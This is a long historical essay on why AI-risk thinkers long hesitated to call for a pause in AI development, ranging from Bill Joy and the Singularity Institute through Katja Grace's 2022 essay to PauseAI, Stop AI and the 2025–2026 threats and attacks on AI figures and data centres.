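This passage also makes it hard to believe that Bostrom was choosing policies to look moderate, since a proposal for pre-emptive strikes could have damaged his credibility far more than a proposal for a research moratorium. He also wanted to build public awareness of existential risks so that political debate about countermeasures became possible, which someone who feared attention would be unlikely to recommend. He may still have minded looking like an enemy of technology more than he minded looking warlike, but nothing in his policy recommendations suggests this.

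### A treaty that would be "difficult to enforce"

The Singularity Institute dismissed Joy's proposal in a few lines of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short summary of its position. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote that concern about AI had led Joy and others to suggest restricting such technologies worldwide. They answered that a well-designed AI could bring equally enormous benefits, such as eradicating diseases and averting nuclear war. They argued that these benefits, together with the competitive advantages of AI, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce".

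The two reasons are connected, since the more people want something, the harder it is to forbid. But difficulty is a weak objection in a document that goes on to propose guaranteeing a machine's motives through a million changes to its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues set relinquishment aside partly because it was difficult, yet they made the guarantee a research programme without comparing how difficult the two were.

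They did see a danger in competition, and they wanted to encourage the study of international cooperation to avoid an arms race that the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. They also admitted that the Institute was too small to do all the research it recommended, and that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. A small group that could not say when it would arrive had little prospect of getting a treaty, whether or not its members wanted one.

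They seem to have worried more about being associated with science fiction than with Joy. They called a robot rebellion "the stuff of science fiction" and said they were interested in analysis, "not storytelling", but they cited Joy without embarrassment and did not mention Kaczynski or Luddites.

Other writers had been less dismissive of bans. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wrote mainly about genetic engineering, suggested in 2003 that people should also stop research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as many subjects as a person can. His precedents included China, which gave up long sea voyages in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy some existing ones. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who wrote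 for much the same readers as Yudkowsky, pointed out that progress in computing depended on a few expensive chip factories that nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate.

The lawyer Grant Wilson drafted the most detailed plan, a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, countries would have to regulate it or even prohibit it for a time.

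By the early 2010s, most writers who had considered giving up the whole field rejected the idea, arguing that no society had permanently given up a technology with so many uses and that nobody could draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research. They also pointed out that McKibben's precedents had not lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. That is a good objection to permanent relinquishment, but it is weak against a pause, because people who needed time to make AI safe would have welcomed a delay of two centuries.

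A more practical obstacle was that most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, so politicians had no reason to regulate it. This obstacle could disappear as soon as opinion changed, unlike the supposed ability of developers to get round any ban.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Some people influenced by the Singularity Institute did ask researchers to stop. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) described how commenters responded when he blogged about OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. Many told him that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and that they hoped he would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure was "committing the Holocaust". Others emailed him similar messages.

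Goertzel thought that the last commenter was probably not directly affiliated with the Institute, and his own history with it was friendly. In 2008 the Institute and his company jointly provided OpenCog's first funding, and he had held the title of director of research at the Institute. The Institute thus helped pay for an attempt to build AGI about six years after Yudkowsky realised that his own plans were disastrous. It later dropped the project, and by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical AGI work. But an organisation that secretly wanted a halt and was afraid to say so would hardly have funded OpenCog.

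The "Scary Idea" was that advanced AGI would very probably destroy humanity unless its builders first found a provably safe design. Goertzel accepted that AGI could in the worst case cause extinction, but he doubted that a machine would suddenly become superintelligent, and doubted even more that anyone could prove a practical design safe. He wanted to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. He wrote that humanity might then go ahead or might "pause AGI development because of the risks".

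He opposed an immediate halt because it would delay cures for disease, and he parodied the Holocaust remark by saying that people who avoided building beneficial AGI were "killing my grandma". He also said the human race would not voluntarily stop technological progress, whatever Joy, McKibben or the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote. He considered the Scary Idea potentially harmful and was glad that few people believed it.

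Goertzel mentioned Joy only to say that Joy's writing would not stop progress. He did not call the commenters Luddites or compare them with Kaczynski. Although one of them had likened his work to mass murder, he did not say that he feared an attack. The commenters do not seem to have worried about looking extreme. They confronted one researcher in public but did not ask a government to act, perhaps because a researcher might listen.

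### The bombing in Mexico

In August 2011, ten months after Goertzel's post, Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist at the Monterrey Institute of Technology, received a parcel the size of a shoebox. *Nanotechnology*, an excerpt from a Nature investigation posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, says the label announced an award. Herrera shook the box, felt nervous, and took it down the hall to Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher, who opened it. The bomb inside injured both men. According to Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011), doctors expected them to recover, and the group that claimed the attack named Kaczynski as an inspiration.

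*Terrorists attacking robotics and nanotech*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, quotes a Nature report on statements by the group behind the attack. The group predicted that self-aware AI would come to dominate the world, and accused the scientists working on such technology of extending the control of "the system". Many LessWrong readers also expected AI to dominate the world unless its designers were extremely careful. An outsider who knew only their forecast might have grouped them with the bombers.

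The bombers themselves considered the Singularity Institute an opponent. *Terrorists target AI researchers*, another LessWrong post, reproduces a Spanish text in which they denounced an investor in Facebook, evidently Peter Thiel, for putting millions into AI and life extension, and named the Institute as his ally. Its staff therefore had reason to fear being sent a parcel bomb as well as being compared to the bombers.

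In *Stand up against the anti-technology terrorists* (2011), the victim's brother, the physicist Gerardo Herrera Corral, called on readers of Nature to resist. Anyone who asked scientists to abandon AI that month would have done so just after two scientists had been hospitalized. No known document shows that anyone at the Institute had wanted to call for a halt and dropped the idea because of the bombing, though staying silent would have been reasonable.

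### LessWrong's rule about violence

LessWrong's users discussed whether fear of AI could justify violence. The title of one thread, *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, refers to the heroine of the Terminator films, who tries to kill an engineer before his work can lead to murderous machines. One commenter suggested "non-abhorrent solutions", including working on Friendly AI and talking to AGI researchers, and said some of those researchers would listen.

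In December 2012, after a user posted about violence against real people, Yudkowsky proposed letting LessWrong moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable people or groups, except aliens and hypothetical people in thought experiments. He argued that talking about such violence made it more likely and that it "makes LW look bad". Moderators would also be able to remove discussion of other serious crimes, partly because he considered it incompetent to plan a crime on the internet.

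Many users objected, mostly to the concern with appearances. One was troubled that Yudkowsky had no better argument against violence than public relations. A student who had planned to give the Institute about $100 was no longer sure about donating. Another user warned that having a rule might suggest that members advocated violence often enough to need one. One user supported the rule, observing that it must already be hard to raise money for what outsiders saw as an apocalypse cult, and that being seen as "violent" too would make it harder.

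The thread is the clearest evidence from these years that Yudkowsky worried about being associated with extremists and acted on that worry. But his rule concerned crimes against particular people, and anyone could still argue for a treaty or a moratorium. A group that wanted to campaign peacefully would have had even more reason to adopt the same rule.

The rule may still have indirectly affected discussion of slowing AI. One user asked whether it would cover Branwen's "hypothetical bombing of intel", a reference to the chip maker. Both a regulator and a saboteur could use Branwen's observation about chip factories. If readers thought of sabotage whenever someone mentioned slowing AI, they might also have avoided peaceful versions of the idea, which would be a subtler effect than fear of press coverage.

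### Puerto Rico and the Luddite Award

By 2015, concern about AI had spread to well-known scientists and businesspeople. That January the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference on the technology's future. The organisers said they wanted candid discussion, so they admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

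Researchers may also have wanted to avoid sensational coverage, since many newspapers were then illustrating articles about AI risk with pictures of the Terminator. But no known document records that the organisers kept reporters out because they feared being called Luddites or wanted to conceal support for a halt. Signatories of the open letter that came out of the conference called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial.

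Opponents still applied the word "Luddite" to people who warned about AI. On 21 December 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, which it presented as an "honor" for the year's worst obstruction of innovation (ITIF 2015). The nominees included "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", and states that prohibited red-light cameras. In January, ITIF (2016) reported that the "alarmists" had won with 27 per cent of a public vote.

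ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were "of course" not Luddites themselves, and acknowledged that hardly anyone spent as much on AI research as Musk. But he complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonising AI, which might frighten policymakers and reduce investment. Atkinson linked the two men to neo-Luddites by blaming them for helping people whose views he did not think they shared.

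Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had already replied with Tegmark on 24 December in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also warned about machines more capable than people, and argued that if these two, Bill Gates and Musk were all Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They denied that their movement wanted to slow AI research and said it wanted to ensure that the research could continue, by keeping AI beneficial. They added that AI had attracted more investment than ever while people debated its risks, so the warnings had evidently not frightened investors away.

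People who feared the Luddite label would have written much the same reply as people who sincerely opposed slowing down, but the rest of what Russell and Tegmark wrote helps to distinguish the two motives. They defended an open letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and compared its signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on weapons made from their own discoveries. They were therefore willing to campaign publicly for a ban on one use of AI, and to keep defending the ban after ITIF nominated the campaign for the same award.

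A weapons ban was easier to defend than a general halt, because it had respectable precedents and left their field alone. Still, they asked for a restriction they believed in despite the label. The award also suggests that avoiding calls for a halt gave people little protection, since the alarmists won even though Musk, one of the two people Atkinson named, was funding AI research.

### What people said in 2022

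The most direct testimony about the fear comes from the end of the period. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, spent months asking people why nobody was trying to slow it down. Grace (2022) reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published that December, that her colleagues had usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo", but warned that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

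She divided the explanations into two lists. The first contained opinions she had heard people defend: that a delay would be futile, that convincing enough people was absurdly ambitious, that regulators were too ignorant to help, or that AI would reduce other risks. The second contained motives that people were less likely to endorse, some of which had come up in conversation and some of which she only suspected. One was that people who loved what technology had done for humanity found it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". Another was that the phrase "slow down AGI" made people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the thought as soon as possible.

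These remarks support the idea that association mattered, but they describe something more private than fear for one's reputation, since a person can dislike sounding like a Luddite even when alone. They are also weaker evidence than the arguments people made openly, because they come from the list that mixes reports with Grace's own guesses.

Grace also quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who stated the fear openly. His first reason against trying to slow AGI through regulation was that it would fail, because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He added that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates "as their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He was worried about what AI researchers would think, not newspapers or the public, and "Luddites" was only one of the insults he expected.

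The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote more about friendship with AI researchers than about insults. In Grace's summary of his *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), a slowdown might hand the lead to less careful companies or countries, worldwide coordination looked extremely difficult, and agitation would betray the AI researchers who were friends of the safety community. Their goodwill helped get laboratories to take safety seriously. Alexander later objected when readers cited him as an authority against slowing AI, because he had meant to survey opinions, not defend one side.

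Grace answered that AI researchers had no right to endanger everyone, so asking them to be careful did not betray them. If campaigners feared that researchers would punish them, she argued, they should say so. She also asked who "we" were in these arguments, much as Yudkowsky had once asked Joy. Even if people in AI safety could not campaign without losing friends, she added, plenty of others could.

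#### Grace's arms race

Grace used a simple game to examine the fear of losing a race. Two countries each decide whether to build AI. A country that builds gives up 1 unit, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 units from the other. But if either country builds, both lose everything they have, 10 units each, with probability *p*. The average results for the country choosing a row are as follows.

| | The other builds | The other refrains |
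|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45 per cent, building is better whatever the other country does, and the result is an ordinary arms race. Above 90 per cent, refraining is always better, because the possible gain does not justify the risk. Between those values, each country does best by copying the other. Grace worked through the cases of no risk, certain disaster and a 50 per cent risk. The 50 per cent case falls in the middle range, where two countries that trust each other can both safely refrain.

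She stressed that she had made up the numbers, and extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. A larger loss from disaster would lower the 45 per cent threshold but leave the 90 per cent one unchanged, because once the other country builds, disaster is equally likely whether or not the first country builds too. The game also assumes that the two sides agree about *p*, but a country that thinks the risk is 5 per cent will build even if its rival is sure it is 95 per cent.

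Yudkowsky's argument in 2022 depended on this disagreement. In passages that Grace quoted, he wrote that if the most careful labs stopped, Facebook's would destroy the world perhaps a year later, because the people in charge there openly scorned talk of AGI safety. He argued that graphics chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so five more dangerous projects would appear within two years of the first. Restraint by the leading labs would therefore only delay the disaster, in his view, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

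By then Yudkowsky expected AI to kill everyone, so he no longer had his old reason for wanting it soon. If he had opposed a halt mainly because he thought it undesirable, we would expect him to have begun campaigning for one. Instead, he repeated his 2001 claim that nobody could stop all the developers. Grace also reported that he worried about alienating the leading laboratories by spreading fear. That was a worry about backfire, but his argument about chips did not depend on it.

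#### Different standards for different plans

Grace's sharpest criticism was that researchers had held a halt to a stricter standard than their own work. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet dismissed an agreement between laboratories as unrealistic. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about technical safety in 2005, he would have given up.

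She also thought that societies restrain technology more often than her colleagues believed. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, even without a world government to prevent it. Regulators who understood little about AI could still slow it down, because obstructing a project takes much less knowledge than making it succeed. This argument addresses the complaint that officials are ignorant, but not Yudkowsky's older worry that they would force designers to build in the wrong goals.

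A double standard suggests that these people had reasons beyond their stated arguments, but fear of association need not have been one of them. Many were programmers and mathematicians who enjoyed technical problems and disliked political ones, and Grace mentioned the appeal of working out how minds operate. Some also hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. Others had argued that faster development was safer. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Grace quoted in a note, found that speeding up advanced AI "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to the most extreme global risks, because AI would help with the other risks.

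Grace also challenged the label "Luddite". She argued that if AGI was likely to destroy the world, keeping it out of a technological utopia was no more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste. She suspected that the original Luddites also saw the machines they opposed as the opposite of progress.

Some of Grace's readers were already considering an alliance with people whom others called Luddites. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a reply to her essay, reports that friends of its author wanted to join forces with people trying to protect workers' incomes from AI. The author sympathised with Grace's case for delay and had no great objection to telling such allies "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". However, the author worried that the alliance would go further and support policies that made the world poorer. By the end of 2022, people in this circle could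 object to neo-Luddites' aims as well as their public image.

### MIRI's later explanation

In January 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. That May, it described its goal as persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It explained that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and policymakers were more willing to listen than it had expected.

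According to this explanation, the Institute's leaders lost the hope that had made a halt look undesirable, and a halt came to look less impossible. Neither reason depends on what critics might call the Institute. But the leaders were writing after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, and people who explain a change of course tend to choose reasons that make both the old course and the new one look sensible. Their statements are therefore better evidence of why they changed their minds in 2023 than of what they were afraid to say in 2011.

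## Campaigns to pause AI since 2023 and the charge of extremism

People who feared AI began to campaign openly against its development in the spring of 2023, and their experience tests the old reasons for keeping quiet. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that a public campaign would damage the reputation of safety research and lead to unworkable laws. Anyone who remembered Joy's essay might also have predicted that opponents would call the campaigners Luddites or extremists and blame them for other people's violence. Some of these predictions could come true without the others, since a movement can achieve its goals even if its members are often called names.

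### The six-month pause and Yudkowsky's reversal

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. Stuart Russell also signed, although he and Tegmark had denied in 2015 that their movement wanted to slow AI research. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

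Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of graphics chips used to train AI, track every such chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

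In 2001 he had argued that nobody could enforce a ban and that asking for one did harm. He now believed that superhuman AI, built under anything like present conditions, would most likely kill everyone. He thought AI's abilities were improving far faster than anyone's understanding of how to make it safe, and that no laboratory had a workable plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the safety research, and he thought that alone should make a sensible person panic.

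He also had a new reason to address the public. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. In 2001 he had expected ordinary people to panic about robots from films.

He had not become hopeful about governments. In a note added on 31 March he wrote that he did not expect them to adopt the proposal and that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options. The numbers he used in 2001 help to explain why he made the proposal anyway. He had then put the risk of going ahead at 20 per cent and the risk after a failed halt at 60 per cent, so a halt needed a two-thirds chance of success to be worth attempting. Suppose the two figures are instead 98 and 99 per cent. The break-even chance is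 then

1 − 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. Yudkowsky gave no such figures in the article, but he called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen", which implies something close to them. If people are almost certain to die anyway, a campaign that fails cannot make things much worse. He could therefore reverse his advice while remaining as pessimistic about politics as before.

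Yudkowsky later became a little less pessimistic. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls being asked for his opinion of a proposed national ban on new data centres. He replied that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad, and the people who had asked him added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar regulations. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians were sometimes "a lot more sensible" than libertarian literature had led him to believe. In 2001 he had told supporters of a halt to try abolishing nuclear weapons first, but he now treated the slow spread of those weapons as a success, and as proof that governments can restrain a technology without a world dictatorship.

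He did not cite concern for his reputation as a reason for having waited. He did write in TIME that many of the people building these systems expected a disaster and admitted this more readily among themselves than to outsiders. But he thought they kept working because they believed resigning would be futile, since others would go on without them.

### Protesters, authors and signatories

PauseAI, the best-known protest group, began in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, held the first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and that the Future of Life Institute became the group's largest single funder. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US.

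PauseAI forbids violence and rejects even peaceful protest that breaks the law. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid being associated with extreme views. This is the clearest example of the fear of association among the new campaigners, and it changed how they campaigned but did not stop them. Elmore said she had also "kicked out" two activists who wanted to use civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024, and its members protested at OpenAI's offices. One of the founders later held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

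Other campaigners relied on argument and famous names. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller. They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars, so the rule would have covered many universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

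In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Critics would find it hard to place such a politically varied group in any one camp, especially Kaczynski's.

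In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had published a one-sentence statement that asked for much less. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing did not commit anyone to a pause, so the statement is poor evidence of support for one. But it made the danger harder to dismiss as a Luddite's fear, because some of the people warning of it were building the technology.

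### "Luddite", "doomer" and Antichrist

Some of the first critics of Yudkowsky's TIME article, which the magazine had given him one day to write, thought he had called for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. He replied on 30 March that all laws rest on force, and that he had only been honest about what enforcing a treaty might require. He added that calling a proposed treaty "violence" might itself encourage terrorism. The next day he explained that he wanted governments to accept some risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate, and did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. In 2026 he was still complaining that opponents quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he had not used.

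Most people accept that a government enforcing a treaty is different from a man with a bomb. The better objection concerned countries that had not signed the treaty. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their members and that threatening an outsider would be "extraordinary". His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even readers who fully understood the proposal could find it frightening. In 2002, Bostrom had suggested pre-emptive force against countries that refused to restrict nanotechnology, but his suggestion appeared in an academic survey and few people outside his field noticed it.

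The word "Luddite" also returned. The investor Peter Thiel gave the first of four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco on 15 September 2025. SpaceDaily quotes leaked recordings in which he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and as "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Thiel thought the Antichrist would constantly warn of existential danger and demand strong regulation. He feared that an Antichrist might take over a world government, which he believed had already begun to emerge in financial rules.

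Thiel's description does not fit Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop one kind of AI research and had considered an exemption for AI trained only to solve problems in biology. Gizmodo pointed out that Thiel had once funded him. In 2011 the Mexican bombers, who opposed technology, had treated Yudkowsky as an enemy and denounced Thiel as an ally of his institute. Fourteen years later, Thiel presented Yudkowsky as a typical Luddite. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief.

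In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Robert Bradbury had made the same accusation at the Extropy Institute's conference in 2001. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That August, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

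By then, "doomer" was a more common insult than "Luddite". It mocks a person's pessimism and, unlike "Luddite", has no historical association with breaking machines. It took on a more sinister meaning in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) used "AI doomer" in a headline about a man accused of trying to burn down a house.

Opponents did use such labels, as predicted. The labels do not seem to have deterred many prominent supporters, since most signatories of the October 2025 statement signed it after Thiel, Vance and Sacks had spoken. Scientists with less secure jobs may have been more cautious, but nobody has counted those who declined to sign.

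### Threats and attacks, 2025–2026

In September 2025 analysts at RANE (2025), a risk-intelligence company, knew of only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks against AI infrastructure, though they expected AI to lead to more violence. More serious incidents followed within months. The table lists four that American authorities or news organisations connected with opposition to AI.

| Date | Incident | Reported grievance | Known link to AI campaign groups |
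|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers reported a threat to kill people at its offices | Opposition to advanced AI | The man was a cofounder of Stop AI, which says it removed him in 2025 |
| 6 April 2026 | Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman | Data centres | None |
| 10 April 2026 | A man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Fear of human extinction | He had posted on forums run by PauseAI and Stop AI |
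| June 2026 | Authorities foiled a plan to attack a sports event at the White House | Data centres, among other things | None |

The councilman, Ron Gibson, had supported a data centre project. Angelo (2026), in *A councilmember backed a data center project*, reports that the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, notes that neither Gibson nor his son was harmed, and that many of his constituents had opposed the project but only one turned to violence. The National (2026) cites the Justice Department for the motive in the White House case. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report that by September local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings about data centres.

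People have many reasons for opposing data centres. Fortune (2026) distinguishes communities worried about electricity and water from people who fear that AI will escape human control. Yudkowsky wrote that banning a data centre from a state might hold down electricity bills there but "won't stop the end of the world". An attack on a supporter of data centres may therefore have nothing to do with the movement for a pause, even if newspapers describe both as "anti-AI".

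The attack on Altman's home is harder to separate from the movement. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Investigators said he was carrying an anti-AI manifesto, and they found earlier writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The case was still pending in July, when a hearing revealed new details about his mental health, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports.

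PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and describes the suspect's contact with the group. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. Goldman quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he had asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Members told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there.

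Stop AI was more closely connected to the threat of November 2025, because the man accused of making it had co-founded the group. He allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared. Callers then told police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. By then Stop AI had new leaders, who said they were deeply committed to nonviolence.

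### Whether the campaigns were to blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that anxious young people looking for a purpose can become radicalised by "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even if nobody tells them to be violent. She did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". The Inquirer (2026), a Philadelphia newspaper, quotes a milder version of this point from San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, who asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

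PauseAI argued that organised groups make violence less likely because they give frightened people something peaceful to do and somebody to urge restraint. Without such groups, it said, isolated people would act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman much the same, though she admitted that some members were anxious about being linked to the attack.

The two cases are too few to settle the matter, and they support different sides. Moreno-Gama read what the campaigners wrote, and their rules did not stop whatever he went on to do. The rules kept violent talk off the forum, which protected the group but also meant that nobody there was still arguing with him. The founder of Stop AI had fellow activists, a cause and plenty of peaceful protests to attend, and this was apparently not enough for him either. But thousands of people have heard the same warnings and harmed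 nobody. To measure the campaigns' effect, a researcher would need to know how many frightened people would have become violent without them.

Yudkowsky answered a more philosophical accusation, that anyone who truly believed AI would kill everyone should favour violence. In 2000, Hal Finney had said something similar about Joy's beliefs. Yudkowsky argued that violence would not work. If a laboratory lost its chief executive, investors would replace him, and if one company closed, others would buy its chips. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 per cent of humanity. Only a worldwide ban could help, and only governments could enforce it. He added that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and that attacks had already harmed his cause.

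Readers who commented on the essay found gaps in this argument. One suggested that an attacker might hope to gain time or frighten other executives without expecting to end AI research. Another thought that historians underrate violence because movements that win through it later disguise what they did. A third, who had reviewed studies of protest, was about 80 per cent confident that violent protests do not work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do. These are reasonable doubts about the general claim, but the case of the attack on Altman's home seems clear enough. Nothing suggests that it slowed OpenAI, and because of it PauseAI spent the week of a demonstration at the US Capitol answering questions about a firebomb. Elmore said she felt "really smeared".

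Yudkowsky also explained why guilt by association is partly rational. If society never punished a movement for its supporters' violence, leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. He thought this reasoning had gone too far with AI, because some accelerationists were openly taunting campaigners to turn violent while the campaigners' leaders begged them not to. Punishing the movement whenever anybody attacks an executive gives its opponents a reason to provoke an attack.

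Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, mentioned Kaczynski to The National, a comparison that early AI risk thinkers might have dreaded. But he told Goldman that it was easy to conflate violent groups with people seeking regulation or a pause, and advised listening to those people. He said the original Luddites turned to violence after nobody heard their complaints. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) begins a list of recent attacks with an arson by insurrectionary anarchists in November 2025. Such anarchists were attacking technology long before anyone proposed a pause in AI.

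#### Police and intelligence files

Some officials defined the category much more widely. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* quotes an investigation by WIRED, which obtained more than 1,000 pages of reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres. WIRED concluded that agencies were beginning to watch a "worryingly broad" group they called anti-technology extremists. According to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, critics objected that the behaviour listed as suspicious included taking photographs and attending demonstrations, which are ordinary parts of lawful protest.

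One such bulletin, apparently from Philadelphia's intelligence centre, is dated 4 December 2025, four months before the attacks on Gibson and Altman. The Inquirer (2026), which could not independently verify the document, quoted a critic who called it an effort to "demonize community opposition" to data centres. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company also planned to monitor activism against AI.

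This is the most serious way in which the fear of being linked to extremism came true, because an intelligence agency that compares a campaigner to Kaczynski can put the campaigner under surveillance, while a newspaper columnist who does so can damage a reputation. Prosecutors do not appear to have accused PauseAI or Stop AI of taking part in the April attacks, and most news reports included the groups' denials. The public blame has come mainly from hostile commentators. It is not yet known what officials may do with their files.

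### Public opinion

Americans became much more worried about AI around the time the campaigns began. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. The campaigns can explain little of the rise, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and people could try it for themselves. Krištopaitytė reported that 52 per cent worried about AI in September 2026, five months after the firebombing. Her question may have differed from Pew's, but there is no sign that the violence made people less worried.

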